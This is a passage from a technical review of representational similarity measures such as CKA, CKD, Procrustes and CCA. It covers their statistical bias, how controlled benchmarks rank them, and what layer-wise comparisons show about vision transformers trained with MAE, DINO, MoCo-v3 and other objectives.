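This proof treats the units as a random sample, as in brain recordings, whereas a study of ViTs can record all 768 features. But the argument also works when only the images are a sample. Suppose each network has a single feature. The first network's feature is 1 for a share *p* of all images (*p* < 1/2) and 0 for the rest. The second network's feature is 1 for half of all images, including all those where the first is 1, and 0 for the rest. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two features,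 *p*/(1 − *p*), which is not a polynomial either.

Centered kernel distance (CKD) avoids the division:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)+\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)$$

Each Gram matrix is first divided by its number of units. The formula only adds and subtracts its three terms, so unbiased estimates of them give an unbiased estimate of the whole. Skipping comparisons of an image with itself, as debiased CKA does, is enough to make the last term unbiased. If the units are a sample, the first two terms also require skipping comparisons of a unit with itself. This second correction comes from *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), which shows that CKA is too low when a study records only some of the units, even after the correction for images. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity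 with Limited Neurons*, found the same for CCA. Sampling too few units thus has the opposite effect from using too few images, which raises scores.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of their estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}\le C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{d_X}+\frac1{d_Y}$$

The constant *C* depends on how extreme the units' responses can be. Image complexity does not affect the rate, so natural photographs don't require exponentially more data than simple patterns. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the networks clearly differ and to $\varepsilon$ when they are nearly identical.

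The bound implies that the numbers of images and units should increase together. With 768 sampled units per network, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images lowers $\varepsilon$ by only a quarter, because the terms for the units remain. That limit does not apply if the 768 features are the whole layer rather than a sample. Tests on random networks, trained convolutional networks and recordings from monkeys followed the predicted pattern, but the variance of CKA behaved much less regularly. Xiong and colleagues did not work out the bound's constant, so the bound gives the rate at which the error shrinks but not its size in a given study. They suggest estimating that size by resampling images and units.

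CKD is harder to interpret than CKA. It has no upper limit and, like unnormalised Procrustes distance, depends on the scale of the activations. A CKD of zero means that the two centred Gram matrices match, but no fixed value indicates that the representations are unrelated. To tell whether two layers are more similar than chance, a researcher still needs their HSIC, which averages zero when the layers are unrelated. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is better than CKA.

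## Controlled tests of the measures against known answers

The formulas show which differences each score responds to, but not which differences matter. In controlled tests, researchers assemble networks in which some pairs should be more alike than others, compute each score for every pair and check which scores recover the expected order. Most of these tests use only the order of the scores, so they work even though 0.8 means different things for CKA and Procrustes.

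The expected order is an assumption, and Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) distinguish two sources for it in *ReSi*. "Grounding by design" bases the order on how the networks were built, so two networks trained on the same labels should have more similar representations than two trained on different labels. "Grounding by prediction" bases it on the networks' behaviour, so networks with different outputs should also have different representations.

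### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

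Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, and RBF CKA did about as well at its two larger bandwidths. Linear regression reached 45.4%, PWCCA 11.1%, SVCCA 9.9% and mean CCA 1.4%. Changing SVCCA's variance threshold did not improve its accuracy.

Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, which points to a systematic error, likely caused by layer width. The first layers of this network have 16,384 values per image (16 channels at 32 × 32 positions), while the last hidden layer has 64. Chance correlations inflate CCA in wide layers, so wide layers may score highest regardless of their depth.

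Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. This second experiment is more relevant to ViTs, whose blocks all have the same width. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and MLP, so guessing would be right 8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches at four points within a sublayer.

| Measure | After normalisation | After learned rescaling | After attention or MLP | Residual stream |
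|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 of the median | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CCA, mean of squares | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| SVCCA, plain mean | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

Linear CKA is no longer the best measure here, and in the residual stream it does worse than every measure in the table except linear regression. Skip connections make neighbouring layers similar, so the differences between them may lie in lower-variance directions, which linear CKA gives very little weight.

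The learned rescaling after normalisation raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6%, so separate training runs must learn similar feature scales. The rescaling did not change CCA's accuracy, because CCA ignores the scale of individual features.

The 99.3% result is weak support for using linear CKA on ViTs. The translation results are more relevant, although those models process text. Both experiments also assume that two training runs perform the same computation at the same depth. That is reasonable when the runs share an objective, but nobody knows in advance which block of MAE should match which block of DINO. The test also checks only whether the right layer scores highest, so a measure that gave 0.99 to the right layer and 0.98 to all the others would pass.

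### Deleting components and changing seeds

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) requires a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do and to ignore changes that don't. The paper mainly studies BERT, a language transformer whose base version has 12 layers of 768 features, like ViT-B.

The first test compared BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than either was to layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance made the same distinction only for layers four or five steps apart.

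The second experiment reversed the ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a linear classifier (a probe) on the remaining components to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. They called a deletion detectable once it changed the representation more than changing the random seed typically does.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
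|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy began at 80%, and guessing gives 50%. More than half of that 30-point gap had disappeared before CKA showed a larger difference than an ordinary change of random seed produces.

CKA weights each component by the square of its variance, so if a layer has a few strong components, CKA is likely to stay high even when most of the others are deleted. Suppose a layer has 768 components and the variance of the *i*-th is proportional to 1/*i*. If all but the 23 strongest are deleted (97% of the components), the CKA between the original and reduced layers is 0.99, while the normalised Procrustes similarity is 0.72.

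Ding and colleagues then replaced the two pass-or-fail tests with a graded one:

1. Collect representations that vary in some respect, such as depth, seed or number of deleted components.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For each of the others, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

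The table gives Spearman correlations. For images, Ding and colleagues used a 14-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and they could not compute PWCCA because there were more features than images.

| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and depth | film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
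| BERT: fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: both seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: both seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: seed and depth | CIFAR-100 (probe) | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: seed | corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

In the third row, 100 copies of one pretrained BERT did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. On pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores on ordinary sentences only, yet the scores partly predicted these failures. Some differences between seeds therefore affect behaviour, which weakens the assumption behind both the layer-matching test and Ding and colleagues' first experiment.

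They recommend Procrustes because it was first or close to first on most tasks. That advice depends on the language results. On images, Procrustes and CKA averaged 0.303 and 0.307, and neither was closely related to accuracy on corrupted images.

Probe accuracy is also an imperfect standard, because the information available in a layer may have little to do with what the rest of the network uses. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) make this point in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* and instead propose removing groups of units and measuring the change in the network's own performance.

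### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues ran six tests on 24 measures, using graph, language and vision models. The vision models are five convolutional networks and two ViTs (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32), trained on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet.

1. **Accuracy.** Ten models differ only in seed. Less similar pairs should differ more in accuracy.
2. **Outputs.** The same pairs should also disagree more on individual images.
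3. **Random labels.** Groups of five models learn from labels of which a different share is random.
4. **Shortcuts.** An artificial feature in the training images gives away the label, more reliably for some groups than for others.
5. **Augmentation.** The groups differ in how heavily their training images are altered.
6. **Layers.** Within one network, layers farther apart should be less similar.

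In tests 3 to 5, pairs from the same group should score higher than pairs from different groups. Success is measured by the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair scores higher than every different-group pair. The other tests use Spearman correlation, with the sign set so that higher is better. The table shows six measures on ResNet18, the vision example that the paper presents in detail.

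| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Neighbour overlap | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
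| PWCCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

No measure was best in all three domains. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap was best for vision, and Procrustes was consistently in the upper half. Neighbour overlap here is the number of shared neighbours among the ten nearest by cosine similarity, divided by the size of the union of the two sets. For any one image, it increases whenever mKNN does, so the result probably applies to mKNN too.

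Neighbour overlap may not be the best measure for ViTs. The vision ranking combines two ViTs with five convolutional networks, and the order of the measures changes between architectures. On ResNet18, for example, CKA equals or beats neighbour overlap in five of the six tests.

Klabunde and colleagues started with two ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and trained them further as classifiers. Except in the layer test, they compared only the last layer's CLS token. The benchmark therefore measures how well a score detects differences in the later training of supervised ViTs, but changing the training objective may alter representations in other ways.

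Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models behaved as intended, for example that those trained with shortcuts relied on them. They acknowledge that models with identical behaviour can still differ internally. The layer test's assumption can be false for ViTs, as BEiT's X-shaped heatmap showed, so a measure that correctly captured such a pattern would score lower on the test.

Small choices in computing a score also mattered. For ResNet18, two versions of Procrustes scored 0.71 and 0.58 on augmentation, although they differ only in whether each matrix is first divided by its norm.

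### Separating families of models

The models in the next test are closer to those in ViT comparisons. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, collected 35 published models, all trained on ImageNet-1k, and sorted them into six families: supervised and self-supervised convolutional networks, supervised and self-supervised ViTs, and two hybrid architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin. They averaged each ViT's patch tokens near the output and tested whether models from the same family scored higher with each other than with models from other families. Their measure of separation is

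$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores within a family or between two families. A *d′* of 2 means that the two means are two standard deviations apart. The expanded study by Wu and colleagues in 2026 added CKA and the CCA measures.

| Measure | *d′* in 2025 | *d′* in 2026 |
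|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | – | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | – | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | – | 1.02 |

Soft matching pairs individual features of the two models, and can split a feature between several partners if the widths differ. The Procrustes score here is Wu and colleagues' feature-by-feature version, not the normalised similarity. Linear predictivity is the average correlation between one model's features and the best linear prediction of them from the other model. These three measures, in that order, allow increasingly flexible fits, and the separation between model families falls as flexibility increases. A flexible fit can remove the differences that distinguish one family from another.

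Results vary a good deal around these averages. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a *d′* of 3.95 would mean that a random same-family pair outscored a random mixed pair 99.7% of the time. When Wu and colleagues pooled all the pairs in 2025, the figure for RSA was 92.6%. Some families must therefore be much easier to separate than others. According to the 2026 study, individual measures also separate some pairs of families well and fail on others.

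Only one of the 15 pairs of families compares supervised with self-supervised ViTs, so a high average *d′* does not show that a measure distinguishes training objectives within one architecture. Wu and colleagues state that RSA, CKA and soft matching reliably separate supervised from self-supervised models of the same architecture, "particularly CNNs", so the separation may be weaker for ViTs.

The self-supervised ViT family is also a mixture of two DINO models, one MoCo-v3 and two MAE models, so six of its ten internal pairs compare a masked model with a joint-embedding one. A measure that correctly showed MAE to be unlike DINO would give these pairs low scores, which would lower its *d′*.

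The 2026 study suggests that self-supervised models do not form a consistent group. It combined seven measures by similarity network fusion, which turns each measure into a graph of models and strengthens the links that several graphs share. Wu and colleagues describe all self-supervised models in the combined graph as one cluster, across both architectures, but they also report that the supervised models ConvNeXt and Swin cluster with MAE, which is self-supervised. The self-supervised clusters also changed with CIFAR-10 images. The fused score had a *d′* of 12.42, but fusion strengthens links between close neighbours and suppresses weak ones, so it would sharpen almost any existing clusters.

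Ranking measures by how well they separate model families assumes that the families should separate. In 2025, Wu and colleagues called this a human intuition and acknowledged that models from different families may converge. If two objectives did lead to the same representation, a measure that correctly scored them as the same would rank last.

### Agreement with behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, argue that a difference between representations matters if it appears in behaviour. They compared 19 vision models, including ViTs and some untrained networks, on 17 sets of images such as sketches, silhouettes and objects with the texture of something else. For each model they trained a linear classifier on the activations, then measured how closely each pair of models agreed in class probabilities,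 confusions between classes and which images they classified correctly.

The comparison used one table of behavioural similarity between models and one table of representational similarity for each measure. The correlation with the behavioural table was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.64 for linear CKA, 0.52 for RSA, 0.26 for linear predictivity and 0.19 for CCA.

The inclusion of untrained networks may explain much of this ranking. Every behavioural measure separated trained from untrained models with a *d′* of at least 1.82, but none separated architectures by more than 0.65. Among the similarity measures, Procrustes separated trained from untrained models with a *d′* of 3.70, compared with 0.87 for linear predictivity and 0.53 for CCA. A measure could therefore correlate well with behaviour largely because it separates trained from untrained networks. A correlation computed on trained models alone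 would be more informative for comparing pretrained ViTs, which requires finer distinctions.

The image sets are also small, and many contain 160 to 1,280 images. The smallest have fewer images than features, so CCA was unlikely to perform well on them. Its poor result is weaker evidence of how it would perform on 50,000 images.

Bo and colleagues point out that their results depend on using a linear classifier and on object recognition as the task. A different readout, such as one that uses only a few features, could change which models count as similar.

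### Why the rankings differ, and which test fits a question about ViTs

Much of the disagreement comes from weak principal components. Separate training runs tend to share their strong components and differ in their weak ones, so a measure that ignores weak components, such as CKA, does well at matching layers across seeds. CKA does badly on the deletion test for the same reason, because that test removes the weak components. Procrustes gives weak components more weight than CKA does and less than CCA, which may be why it usually ranks near the top.

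Architecture causes a similar conflict. In Bo and colleagues' study, soft matching distinguished architectures best, but behaviour hardly differed between them. So a measure can do well on a test of family separation by detecting differences that have little bearing on behaviour.

The choice of measure should therefore follow from the question, and the table lists the most relevant evidence for four common ones.

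| Question about two ViTs | Closest test | Measures it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which block of one corresponds to which block of the other? | Layer matching in transformers | RBF CKA or squared CCA in the residual stream; CKA after the learned rescaling | All the networks shared one objective and processed text |
| Can a linear classifier find the same information in both? | Deleting components | Procrustes or PWCCA | Language models only |
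| Do they give the same answers on the same images? | ReSi's output test; Bo and colleagues | Neighbour overlap; Procrustes or CKA | Mostly supervised models, some of them untrained |
| Does the objective leave a recognisable mark? | Family separation | RSA or CKA | MAE shares a family with DINO and MoCo-v3 |

None of these tests answers the last question directly, but ReSi's design could be adapted to do so. A researcher would train ViT-B/16 from five seeds with each of four objectives, on the same images. The 20 models would give 40 pairs that share an objective and 150 that don't. If the objective affects the representations, a useful measure should rate the pairs that share one as more similar. The 40 pairs would also show how much similarity varies with the seed alone. Published models rarely show this variation, because most laboratories release one training run per objective and size.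 Without that information, a CKA of 0.6 between DINO and MAE is hard to interpret, since two DINO models from different seeds might not score much higher.

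## Layer-by-layer studies of pretrained vision transformers

Raghu and colleagues computed CKA between all pairs of layers in supervised ViTs and ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million labelled images. Representations were much more uniform across the layers of the ViTs than across those of the ResNets, which split into clear lower and upper stages.

The skip connections behind much of this uniformity affect CLS tokens and patch tokens at different depths. Raghu and colleagues compared the length of the vector that each skip connection carries with the length of the update added to it. In the first half of the network, the updates were relatively small for the CLS token and larger for the patch tokens. This pattern reversed in the second half. Heatmaps of CLS tokens and patch tokens from the same model may therefore show their main changes at different depths.

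Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, tracked the similarity between layers during training. They trained a supervised ViT-S/16 on 100 ImageNet classes for 100 epochs and compared CLS tokens between layers on a fixed set of 1,000 validation images, using linear CKA and SVCCA. Averaged over layer pairs, both scores fell sharply early in training and then levelled off. At the end, neighbouring layers were still very similar, with layers 4 and 5 the least similar neighbours. Kapil and Upla interpret the fall as growing specialisation and speculate that a new stage of processing begins around those two layers.

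Chance inflation probably doesn't explain the fall in CKA. It grows with the effective number of dimensions, which rose during training in an earlier study by the same researchers, so it should have raised CKA. But this result comes from one supervised model, and nobody knows whether DINO or MAE follows the same pattern.

### MAE against DINO and MoCo-v3

Shekhar and colleagues kept the architecture and training images fixed and varied the objective. They compared the released ViT-B/16 versions of MoCo-v3, DINO and MAE, all trained on ImageNet, and trained replicates of each to check that the observations held.

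MoCo-v3 and DINO matched closely at equal depth until the last three blocks, where they diverged. MAE was very dissimilar to both. Its layers corresponded to theirs only in groups, with its first quarter resembling their first half and its remaining three quarters resembling their second half.

A separate measurement supports the boundary after the first quarter of MAE's blocks. Shekhar and colleagues classified images by their 20 nearest neighbours after every block, and MAE's accuracy began to fall behind MoCo-v3's after block 3. In the last blocks, the gap was smaller for averaged patch tokens than for CLS tokens, so the CLS token holds much of the class information that distinguishes the joint-embedding models.

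To test whether masking itself makes MAE different, the study also examined Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), which hide patches but learn to match two views of an image instead of reconstructing pixels. MSN's representations were much closer to those of DINO and MoCo-v3 than to MAE's. This suggests that reconstruction contributes more than masking to MAE's distinct representations, although MSN and MAE differ in other ways too.

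MoCo-v3 and MAE differed less in their fully connected layers than in attention and normalisation, and no attention layer in MAE resembled the early or middle attention layers of MoCo-v3. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that attention and normalisation drive the difference between objectives, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. They measured similarity in attention layers from the queries, keys and values, and in fully connected layers from the first linear map of the MLP. All of these are linear maps of normalised tokens, and a linear map can strengthen or weaken a direction without removing any information. The MLP's weights might raise CKA simply by enlarging directions that the two models already share. Repeating the comparison with CCA, which ignores such rescaling, on many more images than features would show whether the difference remains.

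Shekhar and colleagues also compared the effect of the objective with that of architecture. A ViT and a ResNet-50 trained with joint-embedding objectives were consistently more similar to each other than a joint-embedding ViT was to MAE. With masked training, however, a ViT and a convolutional network were more similar than two ViTs with different objectives only when the compared layers were far apart in depth. At similar depths, the two pairs were about equally similar.

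### What the probes add

A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can predict an image's class from a layer's representation, which CKA does not measure directly. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of Shekhar and colleagues' probes on CLS tokens, averaged over the five best runs.

| Model | Last layer | Last layer and best intermediate layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
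| MoCo-v3 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| MAE | 67.7% | 69.5% | 70.1% |

Giving the probe all layers raised MAE's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and slightly lowered accuracy for DINO and MoCo-v3. Giving it a second copy of the last layer did not help MAE in the same way, so the larger number of inputs does not explain MAE's gain. A three-layer nonlinear probe added 1.3 points for MAE, while deeper probes added less than 0.5 points for DINO and MoCo-v3.

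Shekhar and colleagues infer that MAE spreads class information over its depth, while the joint-embedding models concentrate it in the last layer. The results are consistent with this, but probing every layer closed only about a quarter of MAE's gap to the other models, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The probes also used only CLS tokens, and MAE's training applies no loss directly to its CLS token, so the results may underestimate the information in its patch tokens.

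The ranking changed for object detection, a task that depends on location. With the pretrained network frozen, MAE reached an average precision of 30.3, compared with 28.8 for MoCo-v3 and 32.6 for DINO. When Shekhar and colleagues trained DINO without its additional small crops, its score fell to 30.0. Removing the crops thus changed the score more than switching from MoCo-v3 to MAE did.

Fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights on labelled images, removed much of the difference in CKA. A fine-tuned MAE was highly similar to a MoCo-v3 trained without labels. The attention and normalisation layers, which had been the least similar, became the most similar, while the late fully connected layers became less similar. Intermediate layers no longer improved the probe, so the last layer now contained the class information they had added.

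Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that CKA alone can't show how fine-tuning brings this about, so they also tracked the weights. They found that MAE's attention weights took a more direct path to their final values than those of DINO or MoCo-v3.

### The last layer of six models

Walmer and colleagues compared more objectives but concentrated on the last layer. They used six ViT-B/16 models (a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT) and scored CLS tokens and patch tokens separately on the same 5,000 ImageNet images.

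DINO and MoCo-v3 were very similar on both CLS and patch tokens. MAE's CLS token was as similar to theirs as to BEiT's. MAE's patch tokens were highly similar to those of DINO and MoCo-v3, while BEiT's were less similar. The supervised model and CLIP had some similarity to DINO and MoCo-v3 on CLS tokens, but little to each other on patch tokens.

Walmer and colleagues take the CLS result as evidence that reconstructing heavily masked images forces a network to learn what an image shows as a whole, but their own tests suggest a more limited conclusion. The table gives the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification on CLS tokens, and the share of points on an object that patch tokens could match to the same points in another image. Each figure comes from the model's best block.

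| Model | Classification, CLS token | Best block | Matched points, patch tokens | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8% | 12 | 28.6% | 9 |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 12 | 30.7% | 8 |
| DINO | 76.1% | 12 | 28.3% | 9 |
| MoCo-v3 | 71.6% | 12 | 25.9% | 9 |
| MAE | 45.2% | 12 | 22.7% | 11 |
| BEiT | 26.8% | 8 | 24.1% | 8 |

MAE's CLS token contains information about the class, since its accuracy is above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. DINO's CLS token is far better for classification, even though the two are similar. The directions they share could partly reflect colour or layout, which CKA does not distinguish from class.

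The table also shows a weakness of comparing patch tokens only in the last layer. CLIP and the supervised model were the best at matching points, but they used patch tokens from blocks 8 and 9, not the last layer. In the middle to late layers of these two models, CKA between the skip connection and the attention output drops sharply, at about the depth where attention concentrates on a few seemingly arbitrary patches. In DINO and MoCo-v3, the skip connection and attention output stay similar. The last-layer scores therefore describe patch tokens that CLIP and the supervised model have already changed considerably, and a comparison at block 8 or 9 might group the models differently.

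In a wider comparison of 20 models, patch tokens from self-supervised models stayed similar across model sizes and patch sizes, while those from CLIP and supervised models were less consistent. But training on labels or captions does not always produce unusual patch tokens. Supervised ViT-B models with 8- and 16-pixel patches and the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches were comparatively similar to DINO and MoCo-v3.

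### Why the two studies disagree about MAE

Shekhar and colleagues found MAE very dissimilar to DINO and MoCo-v3, while Walmer and colleagues found the patch tokens from MAE's last layer highly similar to those of both. The choice of models is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because both studies used ViT-B/16 versions released by the original developers.

The estimator is also unlikely to be responsible, because both studies used the same unbiased formula for minibatch CKA. Shekhar and colleagues used about a fifth as many images, but their results did not change noticeably when they varied the number from about a thousand to a million.

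The studies disagree partly because Walmer and colleagues' result concerns the last layer, whereas Shekhar and colleagues described whole heatmaps. In those heatmaps, the last three quarters of MAE's layers resembled the second half of the other models' layers, so a fairly high score in the last layer is compatible with both studies.

The studies also disagree about DINO and MoCo-v3. Shekhar and colleagues found that the two diverge in the last three blocks, while Walmer and colleagues found them very similar in the last layer. A difference in depth can't explain the disagreement, because both results concern the end of the network.

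The choice of tokens may contribute to the disagreement about MAE, because its patch tokens resembled those of DINO and MoCo-v3 more than its CLS token resembled theirs. Shekhar and colleagues do not state which tokens they used for CKA. However, Walmer and colleagues found DINO and MoCo-v3 very similar on both kinds of token, so the choice of tokens alone would not explain the divergence that Shekhar and colleagues saw.

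The studies measured at different points within the block, which is a better candidate explanation for both disagreements. Shekhar and colleagues' heatmaps include attention, normalisation and fully connected layers, and their results show that the score between MoCo-v3 and MAE depends strongly on which of these is measured. Walmer and colleagues compared the output of the last layer. Neither study tested this explanation on DINO and MoCo-v3.

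The choice of images may also matter, but this is only a guess. Walmer and colleagues' 50 classes might give higher scores than a sample from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Shekhar and colleagues did not test this, since they varied the number of images but not the mix of classes.

A single experiment could settle most of this by running the same images through the released models and computing CKA for CLS tokens, averaged patches and concatenated patches at every measurement point in every block. Until then, the high similarity between MAE and DINO is best described as a result about last-layer patch tokens.

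### Depth patterns in masked models

Researchers have looked for a pattern typical of masked training in heatmaps that compare the layers of a single model. Walmer and colleagues found an X shape, with late layers resembling early ones, in the base and large versions of BEiT. The base version of MAE instead had two blocks of similar layers, divided around the middle, but the large and huge versions had the X shape.

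Their explanation is that late layers return to local detail to reconstruct the image. BEiT has to do this at any size because it has no separate decoder. In a larger MAE, the additional layers may start to do some of the decoding. In support of this, the early part of the large MAE's heatmap resembles the base model's whole heatmap, as if the large model repeated the same stages and then added new ones.

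SimMIM, another masked model, is harder to reconcile with Walmer and colleagues' account. It passes placeholders for the hidden patches through the encoder and predicts the missing pixels with a single linear layer. Because it has no substantial decoder, their account implies that its late layers should return to local detail, as BEiT's do. But in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) found a CKA of about 0.9 to 1.0 between all pairs of SimMIM layers, so any X pattern would be faint. In DeiT, a supervised ViT of the same size, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0.

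SimMIM, MAE and BEiT thus have three different depth patterns at the base size, although all three learn by filling in hidden patches. Xie and colleagues found that MoCo-v3 has a uniform heatmap like SimMIM's, so this uniformity is not specific to masked training.

Xie and colleagues describe SimMIM's layers as having almost the same representation structure. A CKA of 0.9 permits more change than that suggests. Suppose later blocks keep everything in an early layer and add unrelated variation along new directions, with the same participation ratio. If the added variance is *r* times the original variance, then

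$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

In this simple model, a score of 0.9 is compatible with later blocks adding variance equal to 48% of the original, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to 173%. Skip connections make the model a reasonable first approximation, although real blocks can also cancel part of their input. Xie and colleagues compared whole feature maps, which have so many dimensions that chance can raise their scores considerably if the estimator is not debiased.

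To check that the layers were similar, Xie and colleagues loaded nine layers drawn at random from the 18 in the third stage of SwinV2-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and then fine-tuned the model. In human pose estimation, average precision fell from 75.5 to 75.2 after masked pretraining and from 75.8 to 74.9 after supervised pretraining. In depth estimation, the error rose from 0.382 to 0.434 after masked pretraining and from 0.376 to 0.443 after supervised pretraining.

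The masked model tolerated the scrambling better, which is consistent with its heatmap. But the difference was small in depth estimation, and fine-tuning could have helped both networks recover. The experiment also left out MoCo-v3, which should tolerate scrambling about as well as SimMIM if a uniform heatmap does mean that layers are interchangeable.

### Smaller models and a supervised reference

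In *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small ViTs on ImageNet-1k with several objectives. Their ViT-Tiny has 12 blocks but only 192 features and 5.7 million parameters. They pretrained each self-supervised version for 400 epochs, then compared it with a supervised ViT-Tiny trained on the same images, using debiased minibatch CKA on the normalised output of every block. MaskFeat, one of the masked methods, predicts histograms of edge directions instead of pixels.

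| Model | Layers similar to the supervised model | Linear probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | almost all | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| MoCo-v3 | almost all | 62.1% | 76.8% |
| MaskFeat | lower layers | 23.1% | 77.9% |
| MAE | lower layers | 23.3% | 78.0% |
| SimMIM | lower layers | 14.8% | 77.9% |

Models that were more similar to the supervised model tended to have better linear probe accuracy, but not better accuracy after fine-tuning. All three masked models outperformed the others after fine-tuning, even though their upper layers had little in common with those of the supervised model. Low CKA with a supervised model is therefore a poor reason to reject a network intended for fine-tuning on plenty of data.

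Gao and colleagues tested which layers mattered by keeping only the first few pretrained blocks, resetting the rest to random weights and fine-tuning the network. On ImageNet, the lower blocks provided most of the benefit. On smaller datasets, the upper blocks mattered more and MAE lost its advantage. With about 4,000 training images of cats and dogs, for instance, the full MAE model reached 76.5% accuracy and MoCo-v3 reached 87.8%.

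These results may also explain Shekhar and colleagues' fine-tuning result. If supervised training already produces layers similar to MoCo-v3's, a fine-tuned MAE might resemble MoCo-v3 simply because it has become a supervised classifier. The evidence for that similarity comes from ViT-Tiny, so one would need to compare MoCo-v3 with a supervised ViT-B to know whether it holds for the larger model.

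A larger MAE model, ViT-B, matched the supervised ViT-Tiny better in its upper layers than the small MAE did, although the match deteriorated at layer 12. Gao and colleagues then trained a small MAE to copy the larger one's last-layer attention maps while also reconstructing pixels. Its upper layers became more similar to the supervised model, and its accuracy on small datasets improved, without any labels during pretraining. This experiment is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone that weak upper layers limited the small model's performance. However, it does not isolate the role of similarity, because copying attention may improve a network in other ways.

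### The order of layers under a neighbour score

All the comparisons between objectives so far used CKA. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, used information imbalance, a score based on nearest neighbours, to ask whether different vision models pass through the same intermediate steps. To compute it from representation *A* to representation *B*:

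1. For each image, find its nearest neighbour in *A*.
2. Rank all the other images by their distance from the same image in *B*, and note the rank of that neighbour.
3. Average the ranks over all *N* images and multiply by 2/*N*.

The result is close to 0 if *A* and *B* have the same nearest neighbours, and about 1 if they are unrelated. Mahaut and Baroni used 10,000 images, so a score of 0.4 means an average rank of 2,000. That could happen if 60% of images kept their nearest neighbour and the rest had random ones, or if nearly every neighbour moved moderately down the ranking. mKNN would be much higher in the first case than in the second.

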